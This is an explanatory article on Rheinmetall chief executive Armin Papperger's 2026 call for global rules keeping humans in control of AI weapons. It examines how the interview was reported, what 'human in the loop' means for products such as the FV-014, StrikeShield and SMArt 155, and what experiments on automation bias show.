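# Rheinmetall's chief executive and the call for nuclear-style rules on AI in weapons

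## What Armin Papperger said at Eurosatory

In June 2026 Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, called for worldwide rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, so that people and not machines keep deciding when to fire. He compared them to the rules for nuclear weapons. He was speaking to dpa, Germany's largest news agency, at Eurosatory, an arms fair held every two years in Villepinte near Paris. The agency published its report early on Friday 19 June, the last day of the fair. Earlier that week, governments and private organisations had met in Geneva for the first UN gathering on military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

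Rheinmetall, based in Düsseldorf, makes armoured vehicles, guns, ammunition, drones and, more recently, warships. Papperger has run it since 2013. Its share price rose more than tenfold after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Morningstar, *Arms Maker Rheinmetall Slashes Guidance Again as Orders Face Delays*, 2026), but by November 2026 it had lost over 40% in twelve months. Sales were €9.94 billion in 2025 (trend.at, *Rheinmetall senkt Prognose für 2026 erneut*, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026 they reached €8.38 billion, 38% more than a year before, and the backlog at the end of September was €78.0 billion, counting signed framework agreements as well as orders (SmartArena, *Rheinmetall zvýšil deväťmesačné tržby o 38 %, znížil celoročný výhľad*, 2026). The backlog had been €80.5 billion at the end of June (Fiorenza, *Rheinmetall continues sales growth in first half of 2026*,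 2026). The company expects sales of about €13.2 billion in 2026, and at that rate the September backlog amounts to nearly six years of work, so a shortage of customers does not explain Papperger's call for limits. Rheinmetall has lowered its forecast twice this year, first because Germany cancelled a frigate project and then because of delays to armoured vehicles and ammunition.

### His words and the agency's

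The German text is the one to rely on. It appears in full in *Rüstungsbranche*, a two-minute article in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, a regional daily in north-western Germany. Five passages are in quotation marks, and the rest is dpa's wording.

In the quoted passages, Papperger forecasts that "very much will be possible" technologically in the next ten years and adds that "it goes up exponentially". He doesn't say what grows or how fast. On the limits themselves, dpa quotes only a fragment, "where you simply say, here are the limits", and paraphrases the comparison with nuclear weapons just before it. He almost certainly made the comparison, since the fragment has nothing to refer to without it, but it is unclear how far he meant to take it. He is more definite about who should set the limits. He said that no company or individual can do it and that "one has to do that through an ethics council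 or a UN resolution".

He then said that Rheinmetall makes "not a single system" in which a human does not take the final decision. He called this the firm's "ethical approach" and described it with the English phrase "human in the loop", which normally means that a weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike.

dpa paraphrases the rest of his remarks. Papperger said that leaving the last decision to AI would already be technically possible, but that Rheinmetall and its NATO customers do not want to do so. He said things would become difficult if an enemy army somewhere in the world did, and that worldwide rules are important to prevent that.

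German grammar marks these sentences as reported speech, so dpa is clearly attributing them to him, but the paraphrase loses detail. The point about an enemy who lets a machine decide turns one firm's policy into a case for rules that cover everybody, and dpa doesn't quote him on it. "Difficult" might mean that NATO armies would lose engagements, that they would have to give up their own restraint, or only that generals would face awkward questions. The report doesn't make clear which he meant.

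The agency is also the only source that explains the "final decision". It writes that a human always has the last word, meaning that a human decides whether to use force. The opening sentence instead describes the final decision as one about firing the shot. These can be different decisions, because an officer can decide to use force against a column of vehicles well before anybody fires at a particular one.

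DPA's own English version, *Rheinmetall boss urges rules on AI use in weapons* (2026), contains no direct quotations. Any English quotation attributed to Papperger from this interview is therefore either a translation from the German or an agency editor's wording. The English version ran with an archive photograph of him pointing to the warhead on the FV-014, a Rheinmetall loitering munition. This type of armed drone circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes.

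### Limits, a ban or a treaty

The German article's headline describes Papperger as favouring a *Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (a ban on the use of AI weapons), but the word *Verbot* does not appear in the article itself. dpa's English headline uses "rules" instead. StratPost reprinted the English text under the headline *Rheinmetall CEO Urges Human Control of AI Weapons*.

Whether "ban" is a mistake depends on how one reads the German compound, which can mean either that AI may not use weapons or that nobody may use AI weapons. If a person must always make the decision to fire, a machine may not make it, and in that narrow sense the headline is fair. Such a rule would leave everything in Rheinmetall's catalogue on sale, provided Papperger describes the catalogue correctly. The wider reading, a ban on weapons that contain AI, contradicts the article because, according to its picture caption,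 Papperger supports autonomous weapon systems on condition that a human makes the final decision.

Papperger's demand became stronger as other outlets passed on the report. In the Austrian daily Kurier's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026), an AI-written summary says he called for "binding" rules. The word appears in neither his quoted remarks nor dpa's paraphrase. The Austrian news agency's version, in trend.at's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026), also omits it.

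A day later the investor service boerse-global attributed stronger demands to Papperger. In its article *Rheinmetall CEO Demands Global AI Weapons Ban* (2026), he urges a "UN treaty", wants binding international law, and asks for a UN resolution modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. In the dpa text he named no treaty, and the investor article gives no other source for the claim. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it, whereas a resolution of the UN General Assembly is ordinarily a recommendation. Someone who asks for "an ethics council or a UN resolution" is therefore asking for something much easier to get than a treaty, and probably much weaker.

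The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, also logged the report in its automated monitor of news about harm from AI. In the entry, *Rheinmetall CEO Calls for Ban on Autonomous AI Weapons*, the monitor's software classified the interview as an "AI hazard", its label for harm that is plausible but has not happened. The reasoning is marked "AI generated", and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. The entry is no evidence that the danger is near, because the only event behind it was an interview. It also states as fact that Rheinmetall does not currently produce weapons capable of autonomous lethal decisions, but the only source for this in the dpa report is Rheinmetall's chief executive.

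German politicians, campaigners against autonomous weapons and rival manufacturers do not seem to have answered him in public. Papperger discussed the technology again in September, when Euronews' six-minute video *Größter Rüstungskonzern Deutschlands* (2026) used his words "Die Roboter werden kommen" ("The robots will come") as its headline.

### Driving, proposing and attacking

Much of the confusion about "AI weapons" comes from using one name for machines that do very different things. dpa mentions that Rheinmetall makes drones, military vehicles and ships that steer themselves, partly with the help of AI. This is a statement about steering, not an admission that the company builds weapons that kill by themselves, though a reader could easily take it for one.

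An infantry unit might send an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun to watch a bridge. Software drives it there, using camera images to avoid ditches and find a way round a fallen tree. This is the kind of autonomy a driverless taxi has, and it doesn't determine who fires the gun. A soldier with a screen and a joystick can still do all the aiming and shooting from a kilometre away.

A program can also search the camera picture for possible targets. When a lorry approaches, the program draws a frame around it and labels it as a military vehicle, and the soldier looks at the frame and either presses a button or doesn't. This is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. An army can also run one far from any gun, such as in a headquarters, where it turns intelligence reports into a list of places to bomb.

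In the final case, there is no button. When the lorry approaches, the program matches it to the description of a target and the gun fires. The vehicle is now an **autonomous weapon system**, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human action. People designed it, a commander chose the bridge and a soldier switched it on, but nobody chose this lorry. When people say that a machine "decides" to fire, they need only mean that a sensor reading, run through a program, sets off the weapon without a person acting in between, whether or not the machine thinks.

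The definition does not mention AI. A weapon with 1970s electronics that fires at any sufficiently hot object could meet it, while a drone that uses modern AI does not if a person has to approve each strike. AI changes how many kinds of target a machine can pick out and how cluttered the surroundings can be.

The Austrian Parliament's *Einsatz gegen Vollautonome Waffensysteme*, a motion for a ban, defines the term slightly differently, describing autonomous weapon systems as able to select and attack targets independently "without human control". That wording assumes an answer to the disputed question of what counts as control. A commander who picks the place and the hour, and knows what the sensor reacts to, might reasonably say that he controls the weapon even though he doesn't approve individual shots. "Without further human action" leaves that question open, because people don't have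 to agree on what control is to check whether someone acted.

According to dpa, Papperger stressed that a human always has the last word in autonomous weapon systems. But under the definition just given, a weapon is not autonomous if a human has the last word on every strike. He most likely uses "autonomous" for machines that drive, fly or sail by themselves and carry a weapon. If so, he and the campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons may disagree about less than their vocabulary suggests. The paraphrase by dpa also reads as if it covered everyone's weapons, while his direct quote covers only Rheinmetall's, the only ones he can vouch for.

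The bridge example also helps explain why he could tell dpa that the step is technically possible today. The vehicle, the gun and the recognition program stay the same without the button. Engineers only have to connect an output that previously depended on the soldier. The interview does not cover how often such a weapon would hit the wrong lorry.

### The argument, premise by premise

Papperger was answering a reporter at a trade fair and left a couple of steps in his argument unstated. With those steps added, the argument is coherent.

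The forecast of exponential progress comes first in dpa's text, but someone who thinks it is hype could still accept the conclusion that a rule is needed. If a machine can already take the decision, the rule is needed now, and faster progress only makes it more urgent.

The case for global rules depends on an enemy army that is ready to let machines decide because it expects to win that way. If there were no such army, NATO and its suppliers could carry on as they are, and a company policy would be enough. But such an army also has the strongest reason to refuse the rule or to cheat. Papperger therefore needs the enemy to be dangerous enough to require a rule and cooperative enough to keep it. The superpowers of the Cold War were arguably both, so his case relies heavily on the comparison with nuclear weapons.

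Papperger presents leaving the decision to a human as his company's ethics, but he doesn't explain why a human should make it. Someone who believed that machines would one day make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers might disagree, and he says nothing in the interview that would persuade them.

With the missing steps filled in, and the origin of each one noted, the argument runs like this:

1. What weapons technology can do will grow very fast over the next ten years. (His quoted words.)
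2. It is already technically possible to leave the decision to use force to AI. (dpa's paraphrase.)
3. A human ought to take that decision. (Implied by what he calls the firm's ethical approach.)
4. Rheinmetall builds no system in which a human does not take it, and its NATO customers do not want one. (Quoted for the company, paraphrased for the customers.)
5. An enemy army might leave the decision to AI all the same, and this would put those who hold back in difficulty. (Paraphrase.)
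6. No company or individual can set the limits, because nothing they lay down would bind such an enemy. (The first half is quoted and the reason is implied.)
7. For nuclear weapons the world has managed to set limits, and it can do something similar for AI. (The comparison is paraphrase, and that it can work again is implied.)
8. An ethics council or a UN resolution is the way to set them. (Quoted.)

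Papperger concluded that the world needs common rules, set by an ethics council or a UN resolution, under which humans, not machines, decide when to fire.

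## What it means for a human to take the final decision

Describing Rheinmetall's rule to dpa, Papperger said that a human takes the "final decision" and that there is always a "human in the loop", as if the two phrases meant the same thing. Engineers and soldiers use "human in the loop" fairly precisely, but "final decision" has no settled meaning, and in most attacks people take several decisions that one could reasonably call final.

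### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a guided machine's sensors detect something, a person or a program decides how to respond, the machine acts, and the sensors detect the result. A human in the loop, as in Papperger's phrase, has to approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop a strike once the weapon is active.

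The difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a lorry approaches the unmanned gun vehicle at the bridge just as a jammer cuts the radio link to the soldier. If the soldier is in the loop, the gun does not fire because nobody approved the shot, but if the soldier is on the loop, it fires because nobody objected. So when the radio fails, a weapon with a human on the loop becomes one with a human out of the loop, unless its makers programmed it to stop.

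Supervision also takes time. Even with a key to press, someone who needs a second to notice a mistake and react cannot supervise a weapon that finishes its task in a tenth of a second.

A single weapon can offer all three arrangements and a switch to change between them, so the terms describe how a weapon is operated more than the weapon itself. A manufacturer that promises a human in the loop is either predicting how its customers will use the product or guaranteeing that the product has no other mode. Papperger's statement that Rheinmetall makes "not a single system" without a final human decision sounds like the guarantee, which is much harder to keep.

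### One strike, step by step

Suppose an army is looking for a rocket launcher that keeps firing on a town from somewhere in a wood.

1. Find: a reconnaissance drone films the edge of the wood, and software marks a warm shape under the trees.
2. Identify: an analyst or a program compares the shape with known vehicles and concludes that it is a rocket launcher and not a timber lorry.
3. Track: the drone keeps its camera on the launcher as it moves.
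4. Choose: the staff has found four vehicles and can attack one, so it picks the launcher, along with a weapon to use against it.
5. Approve: an officer allows the attack, perhaps after asking a lawyer about the farmhouse nearby.
6. Launch: a crew fires the weapon.
7. Guide: an operator steers it by video, or a seeker in its nose does.
8. Hit: a fuze sets off the warhead.

The US military divides the same work differently. *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 study by Dahlmann and Dickow for the Berlin think tank SWP, lists six steps in the US military's cycle for moving or newly discovered targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Target" includes legal approval, "engage" covers everything from launch to impact, and "assess" means looking at the damage afterwards.

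The officer's approval in step 5 is final because the crew doesn't have to ask anyone else. But the officer may give it an hour before the explosion, and in that time the launcher may drive off and a school bus may stop in its place. With an ordinary artillery shell, the gunners can't change anything after they fire. The shell flies for a minute or so to the spot they aimed at and explodes there, whatever is on it. Hardly anyone calls the shell autonomous, because it doesn't select a target.

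The crew launches a loitering munition before choosing its target, then finds, identifies and selects one while the drone is in the air. The order to dive therefore matters much more than the approval to launch. If the drone allows it, the operator can still break off the dive in the last few seconds.

An officer can also approve a description of a target rather than a particular vehicle, such as any rocket launcher in this wood until six o'clock. A weapon whose seeker recognises rocket launchers then finds, identifies and chooses one by itself. The officer made the last human decision, which was to use force, but did not decide to strike that particular launcher and may not have known it existed.

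Papperger's sentence can therefore be read strictly or broadly. On the strict reading, a person considers each target and approves each strike. On the broad reading, a person decides to use force at some place and time against some kind of target and leaves the rest to the machine. The broad reading is true of almost any weapon, even a landmine, because a person decided to lay it.

### Approval, control and judgment

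In its strict sense, Papperger's "human in the loop" requires only that a person approve the strike, regardless of what that person knew or how long they had to think.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask for more than Papperger does when they call for "meaningful human control". Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, trace the phrase to Article 36, a non-governmental organisation in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On this view, people must understand each use of force, be able to limit it and be accountable for it. A person who merely releases an attack after software has filtered the information is not really part of the decision. Papperger's test may therefore be met without satisfying Article 36's, as may well happen when a soldier sees a lorry framed and labelled as a military vehicle and presses the button.

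Critics object that this standard goes too far, because commanders already receive much of their information automatically and in filtered form. Dahlmann and colleagues accept this but still defend the standard. They think the objection calls for a more detailed account of human control, rather than for giving up the idea. Experiments are needed to find out how well people actually check a machine's suggestions.

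The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, uses a related idea that is easier to apply to particular weapons. It asks that the last human decision be reasonably close in time and space to the weapon's effect, and that the user be able to predict what the weapon will do. A person wouldn't have to approve every strike, but the delay would count against a weapon that somebody activates on Monday and that explodes on Thursday.

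The United States has a third standard. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the hour, and then let the machine select the individual targets. The directive calls such weapons autonomous weapon systems and defines them in nearly the same words as the usual definition, as the Federation of American Scientists reported when the first version came out in 2012.

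The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", the trade publication Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version appeared. Instead, it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the people who operate them to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

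American diplomats chose the word "judgment" deliberately. Dahlmann and colleagues report that the diplomats rejected "human control" in the Geneva talks because they took it to mean direct manual intervention, which can get in the way of an operation. The American priority is that the weapon carries out the commander's intention, and autonomous functions may help it do so.

American officials don't always keep to this distinction. One told the news site NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is true in the wide sense, though uninformative, but it can't be right in the strict sense, because the directive defines and permits weapons that engage targets without further human intervention. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need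 an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, criticizes this habit of using terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Governments also have no agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, noted in March.

The directive may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still dated its latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, two weeks before dpa published its interview with Papperger, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the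 version to use.

### What Germany means by human control

The German government supported human control for years before it defined the term. In 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow urged it to do so first, for example in a defence ministry strategy paper, so that its call for a worldwide ban would be credible.

By 2021 the German delegation in Geneva had defined human control, as Dahlmann and colleagues summarise. The operator must know enough about the weapon, the target's surroundings and how the two will affect each other. The operator does not need constant physical control, but should be able to rely on the weapon to act as intended and therefore within the law. How much control is necessary depends on what the weapon can do and where an army uses it.

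This standard concerns what the human knows and doesn't mention approval of each strike. Germany still wanted tighter rules for the decision process than the United States did, and it tended to stress the dangers of autonomy, while American officials stressed the benefits. But on whether a human must approve each strike, the German definition of 2021 is closer to the American directive than to Papperger's "human in the loop". If Papperger means the phrase strictly, he is holding his company to a rule that the German government did not set.

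The four standards can't be ranked from lax to strict, because the same use of a weapon can meet one and fail another. A hurried operator who approves one strike after another meets Papperger's standard but not Article 36's. A commander who thoroughly understands a missile-defence gun and leaves it on automatic meets the German definition but breaks a strict reading of Papperger's rule. Rheinmetall sells both weapons whose operators approve each strike and weapons that can be left on automatic.

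### Mission Master and FV-014

The Mission Master is an unmanned ground vehicle from Rheinmetall's Canadian subsidiary. It drives itself and can carry machine guns, grenade launchers or rockets. At a test range near Älvdalen in Sweden, before delegations from six European countries, it fired laser-guided rockets at a vehicle 4 km away, on commands from a remote tablet. Rheinmetall said "human in the loop" meant that the operator has complete control of the weapon "from target acquisition to final fire authorization". By this account, the operator chooses the target, approves the strike and launches the rocket, while the vehicle drives itself. If the description is accurate, Papperger's sentence is true of the Mission Master even in the strict sense.

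The FV-014, the loitering munition whose warhead he pointed to in dpa's photograph, is harder to judge and commercially more important. The German armed forces signed a framework contract for it on 22 April 2026. The contract is worth billions of euros, with a first order of €300 million and an option for tens of thousands of drones, and deliveries should start in the first half of 2027, according to Janes, a publisher of military information.

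Rheinmetall emphasizes the operator's role. Its *Eurosatory 2026* (2026), a press release from the first day of the fair, describes "constant human-in-the-loop control", and its *Successful launch of the FV-014 Loitering Munition System* (2026), released in August, calls the control "permanent". The drone can stay up for 70 minutes, which the company says gives the operator enough time to look around, select a target and decide. The operator can also abort the mission.

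Rheinmetall's product page, *Loitering Munition System FV-014*, advertises automated routines "throughout the entire chain of action", from navigation through identifying and prioritising targets to attacking them. The drones search for a target either steered by a person or on their own, dpa reported in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Rheinmetall setzt bei Kamikaze-Drohnen auf Salven-Schwärme*. The company insists that a person remains involved at all times. These statements are consistent if the software finds, identifies and ranks the targets and a person then approves one of them. In that case, the person still takes the final decision in the strict sense, but does so by approving a target from a list the software produced.

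All this depends on a radio link. The FV-014 has a range of up to 100 km, but its data link reaches only 60 km. A relay, such as a second drone, might cover the other 40 km, or the 100 km might be the length of a winding route that stays within radio range. Otherwise the drone can fly out of contact with its operator. An enemy jammer might also cut the link at a much shorter distance.

Rheinmetall's descriptions of the weapon don't explain what happens if it loses its radio link, and with it the operator's control. They do promise that a "high degree of autonomy" lets it cope with jammed satellite navigation, but that is the separate problem of working out where it is without satellite signals.

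If the drone loses contact with its operator, it could turn back until it regains contact, or come down in an empty place, as dpa reports it does when it finds no target in the time allowed. Either would keep a human in the loop. It could also carry on towards a target the operator had already approved. A person would still have approved the strike, but the "permanent" control would have ended some minutes before impact. Papperger's sentence would be plainly false in the strict sense only if the drone then chose its own target.

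Under the 2012 version of the US directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its communications link, it was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Rheinmetall could settle the question for the FV-014 by publishing a similar one-sentence rule on its website.

But militaries are under pressure to move decisions from people to machines, and Dahlmann and Dickow give two technical reasons. The first is that a remotely controlled machine usually has to abandon its mission when it loses contact, which can cause delays and endanger the soldiers counting on it. The second is that more sensors and drones produce more data than people can handle, so operators gradually become supervisors.

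The FV-014 shows signs of that as well. One person can control several drones at once, and the new launch container holds eighteen. Rheinmetall advertises mass drone attacks as a way to overload enemy defences. An operator who had to approve eighteen attacks in one minute would have a little over three seconds for each. The human would still be in the loop, but approval that quick would hardly be what Article 36 meant.

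The container is less sinister than it sounds. It can stand in a field without a crew until somebody far away gives the order to launch. Rheinmetall calls it "fully autonomous", according to Fiorenza (2026), in *Eurosatory 2026*, and it has a "sleeper" function for remote activation, but this autonomy consists of a power supply and radio equipment.

### StrikeShield and the best defence of Papperger's sentence

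StrikeShield is an active protection system, equipment on a vehicle that detects an incoming rocket or missile and destroys it just before impact. Radar detects the threat, and a charge on the vehicle's hull breaks it up with a directed blast. Rheinmetall's brochure *StrikeShield* describes the system as automated and as working "in milliseconds", but gives no exact reaction time. An earlier Rheinmetall system of the same type, ADS, selected its countermeasure automatically and needed less than one millisecond to detect and neutralise a threat, according to SPARTANAT's *Danger recognized, danger averted* (2018).

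No crew could trigger StrikeShield at the right moment. The brochure lists a minimum defeat distance of about 10 metres, presumably the shortest range at which the system can still stop a shot. A common type of anti-tank grenade leaves its launcher at a little over 100 metres per second and would cover 10 metres in under a tenth of a second, while people need about a fifth of a second just to react to a light coming on. A guided missile fired from 2 km away would give the crew several seconds, but StrikeShield is designed to wait until the missile is right next to the vehicle, and nobody could time that by hand.

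Engineers decide in advance what counts as a threat, a commander or crew decides when to switch StrikeShield on, and the machine does everything else. A person isn't even on the loop in any useful way, because each interception is over before anyone could stop it. That makes StrikeShield an autonomous weapon system under the usual definition, and it is in series production and in service. Taken strictly, the statement that Rheinmetall makes no system without a final human decision is false.

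But Papperger could give a good answer. Switching StrikeShield on is a human decision, and whoever takes it knows precisely what will follow. The system reacts to objects flying at the vehicle at high speed and acts only within a few metres of the hull. No crew would examine an incoming anti-tank rocket and decide to let it through, so a compulsory approval button would protect nobody and get the crew killed.

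Besides, StrikeShield shoots down rockets, not people. People who object to machines deciding on force worry that software cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, that it reduces the victim to a data point, and that nobody has the killing on their conscience. None of these objections applies to stopping a rocket that somebody else has already decided to fire.

Experts on human control make much the same argument about another Rheinmetall product, MANTIS, a German gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Dahlmann and colleagues count it as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition but conclude that in many settings people have sufficient control over it, even in the mode that runs without human intervention. They argue that how closely people must supervise a weapon depends on the target, the time allowed for the attack, the surroundings, and how person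 and machine work together. A system that stops missiles on the open sea needs less supervision than one that stops fighters from crossing a border. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against very fast attacks do not need the special review by senior officials, as long as they target objects and not people.

The defence's weak spot is the danger to people standing nearby. Rheinmetall raises this itself, mentioning soldiers getting out of the vehicle, infantry alongside it and non-combatants. In its tests, dummies a few metres from an interception ended up with nothing worse than dirty clothes. The company also cites a safety standard that allows fewer than one failure in ten million hours of operation. An army that ran a thousand vehicles for a thousand hours a year each would then expect at most one failure in ten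 years. That rate is impressive if it holds in war, and designing to such a standard is a way for people to exercise control long before anyone fires a rocket.

A more serious difficulty is that if switching a system on counts as taking the final decision, so does releasing a hundred armed drones over a city with orders to attack anything that looks like a soldier. StrikeShield is acceptable because it has a narrow range of targets, affects a tiny area and doesn't aim at people. Papperger could have included those conditions by saying that Rheinmetall makes nothing that selects people, or vehicles with people in them, as targets unless a person approves. StrikeShield and MANTIS in its rocket-defence role would meet that standard.

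### A shell that looks for its own tank

SMArt 155 would not meet a requirement that a human take the final decision. Rheinmetall and the German arms maker Diehl built this sensor-fuzed artillery shell through a joint company called GIWS. Gunners fire it from an ordinary howitzer at an area where they expect armoured vehicles. The shell releases two smaller charges on parachutes high above that area. Each spins as it sinks, so its infrared and radar sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. When the readings match an armoured vehicle, the charge fires a slug of metal down through the roof. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself.

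An officer decides where and when to fire a SMArt 155 shell, and engineers decided years earlier what an armoured vehicle looks like to its sensors. The sensor readings in the last few seconds determine which vehicle is hit, if any. Nobody can call the shell back, and a hit can kill the vehicle's crew. Papperger's sentence is therefore true of SMArt 155 only in the wide sense.

The shell still has much in its favour. The search lasts less than a minute and covers an area perhaps a couple of hundred metres across, so the gunners' information has little time to go out of date. An ordinary barrage on the same area would hit the farmhouse as readily as the tank. The states that wrote the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions evidently saw the ability to find a target as a safeguard. They banned most shells that scatter smaller charges, but exempted those with fewer than ten if, among other things,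 each charge can detect and engage a single target and destroy itself electronically.

American policy would probably count the shell as semi-autonomous when gunners fire it at a column that somebody has seen. The directive reserves that term for weapons meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a column, the shell determines only which tank in the group it hits. When gunners fire at a wood where they merely suspect there are tanks, it is much less clear that anyone has selected a target. The sensors cannot distinguish a tank that is attacking from one whose crew is trying to surrender in either case.

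### RV-008, the drone that waits

Rheinmetall's newest case became public at the start of December 2026. According to *RV-008* (2026), from the German defence news site hartpunkt, the company is developing a small drone that can serve as a strike drone or as a *luftgestütztes Sperrsystem*, an air-delivered barrier. The drone weighs up to 15 kg, flies for 20 minutes and has a range of 20 km.

Defense Express' *Rheinmetall Unveils RV-008, an FPV Drone That Doubles as Smart Mine* describes a drone that can either fly into its target or land and wait as a barrier. Other "ambush drones" take off again when a target comes into view, but the RV-008 stays on the ground until the target enters its kill zone. The warhead then turns towards the target and detonates, and can pierce up to 600 mm of armour. According to the Ukrainian outlet, Rheinmetall offers target recognition as an option. The article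 doesn't identify what sets off the warhead or mention anyone who has to confirm the shot.

An operator might watch the road through the RV-008's camera and fire the charge by radio. A human would then be in the loop, as with the FV-014, though it is harder to maintain a radio link to a drone lying in a ditch than to one in the air. Alternatively, a sensor might set off the charge when a vehicle comes close, which would make the RV-008 a mine that flies to its position. A person would choose the road and arm the weapon, and the next suitable vehicle would trigger it, possibly days later.

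That would be worse than SMArt 155 on the ICRC's test of closeness in time, because SMArt 155 finishes its search in under a minute. If a person walking past could set the weapon off, it would also fall under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Rheinmetall could not lawfully make it in Germany.

Papperger's June statement was about what Rheinmetall makes, so a drone still in development in December doesn't contradict it. Engineers can still add a step that sends the camera picture to an operator before the warhead fires. If they leave that step out and the drone goes into production, his statement will no longer be true.

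## Whether human approval is real control

Papperger's rule protects people only if the human who approves a strike can tell when the machine is wrong. If the program labels a bread lorry as a military vehicle, the soldier at the bridge needs time to look and some information that doesn't come from the program, such as a call to the checkpoint the lorry has just passed. The soldier also needs training, because someone who has never heard that the program mistakes delivery lorries for troop carriers in heavy rain has no reason to doubt it on a wet day. The soldier must have the authority to refuse without first proving the program wrong. The workload must also leave time for these checks, which it won't if a new lorry appears on the screen every ten seconds.

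Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. A soldier could study the same mislabelled picture for an hour and still not discover the bread, and one with three seconds left has no time to call the checkpoint, even with its phone number.

### A hundred targets, ten of them wrong

All the numbers in this example are invented. A program proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. Human reviewers check each target and approve all 90 correct ones. If they catch 20% of the errors, 8 wrong strikes remain, and if they catch 80%, 2 remain. The table also shows the calculation for a program that proposes ten times as many targets.

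| Targets proposed | Wrong targets | Errors caught | Strikes carried out | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20% | 98 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 80% | 92 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 980 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 920 | 20 |

In every row, a commander could truthfully state that a human approved each strike.

Armies buy this kind of software largely to find more targets, and having more targets can cancel out the benefit of careful review. The careful army with 1,000 targets carries out 20 wrong strikes, while the careless one with 100 targets carries out 8. Careful review also takes time. At half an hour per target, 100 targets take 50 hours of work and 1,000 take 500. At twenty seconds per target, one person can review 100 in 33 minutes. If an army increases the number of targets without adding reviewers, they will probably also catch a smaller share of the wrong ones.

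### What the experiments measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Someone may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice was presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed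 their answer about 20% of the time, those with a middling background 25%, and those with the most 16%.

People with a little knowledge seem to trust the most. But the experiment compared different people, so it doesn't prove that a short course would make an operator more gullible. Nor was it necessarily a mistake for participants to change their answers. They averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

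The better evidence on soldiers comes from a newer study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of only the trials in which it was wrong, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

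Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust of machines. The number of trials almost exactly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI merely confirmed the participant's answer. About half the advice was correct, so taken at face value, the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, many of them already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

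The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%, although the gap in handling wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians. No lives depended on the answers, and the design couldn't detect errors of omission.

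A targeting cell differs from the experiment in two more ways. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the machine's proposal first. And about half the advice was wrong, which would keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore be worse at catching the errors of a program that is right nine times out of ten than those of one that is right half the time.

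The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. It was sensible to give more weight to a tested adviser, but the cadets could not check the researchers' description. In an army, that description would come from the manufacturer or the procurement office.

### Lavender in Gaza

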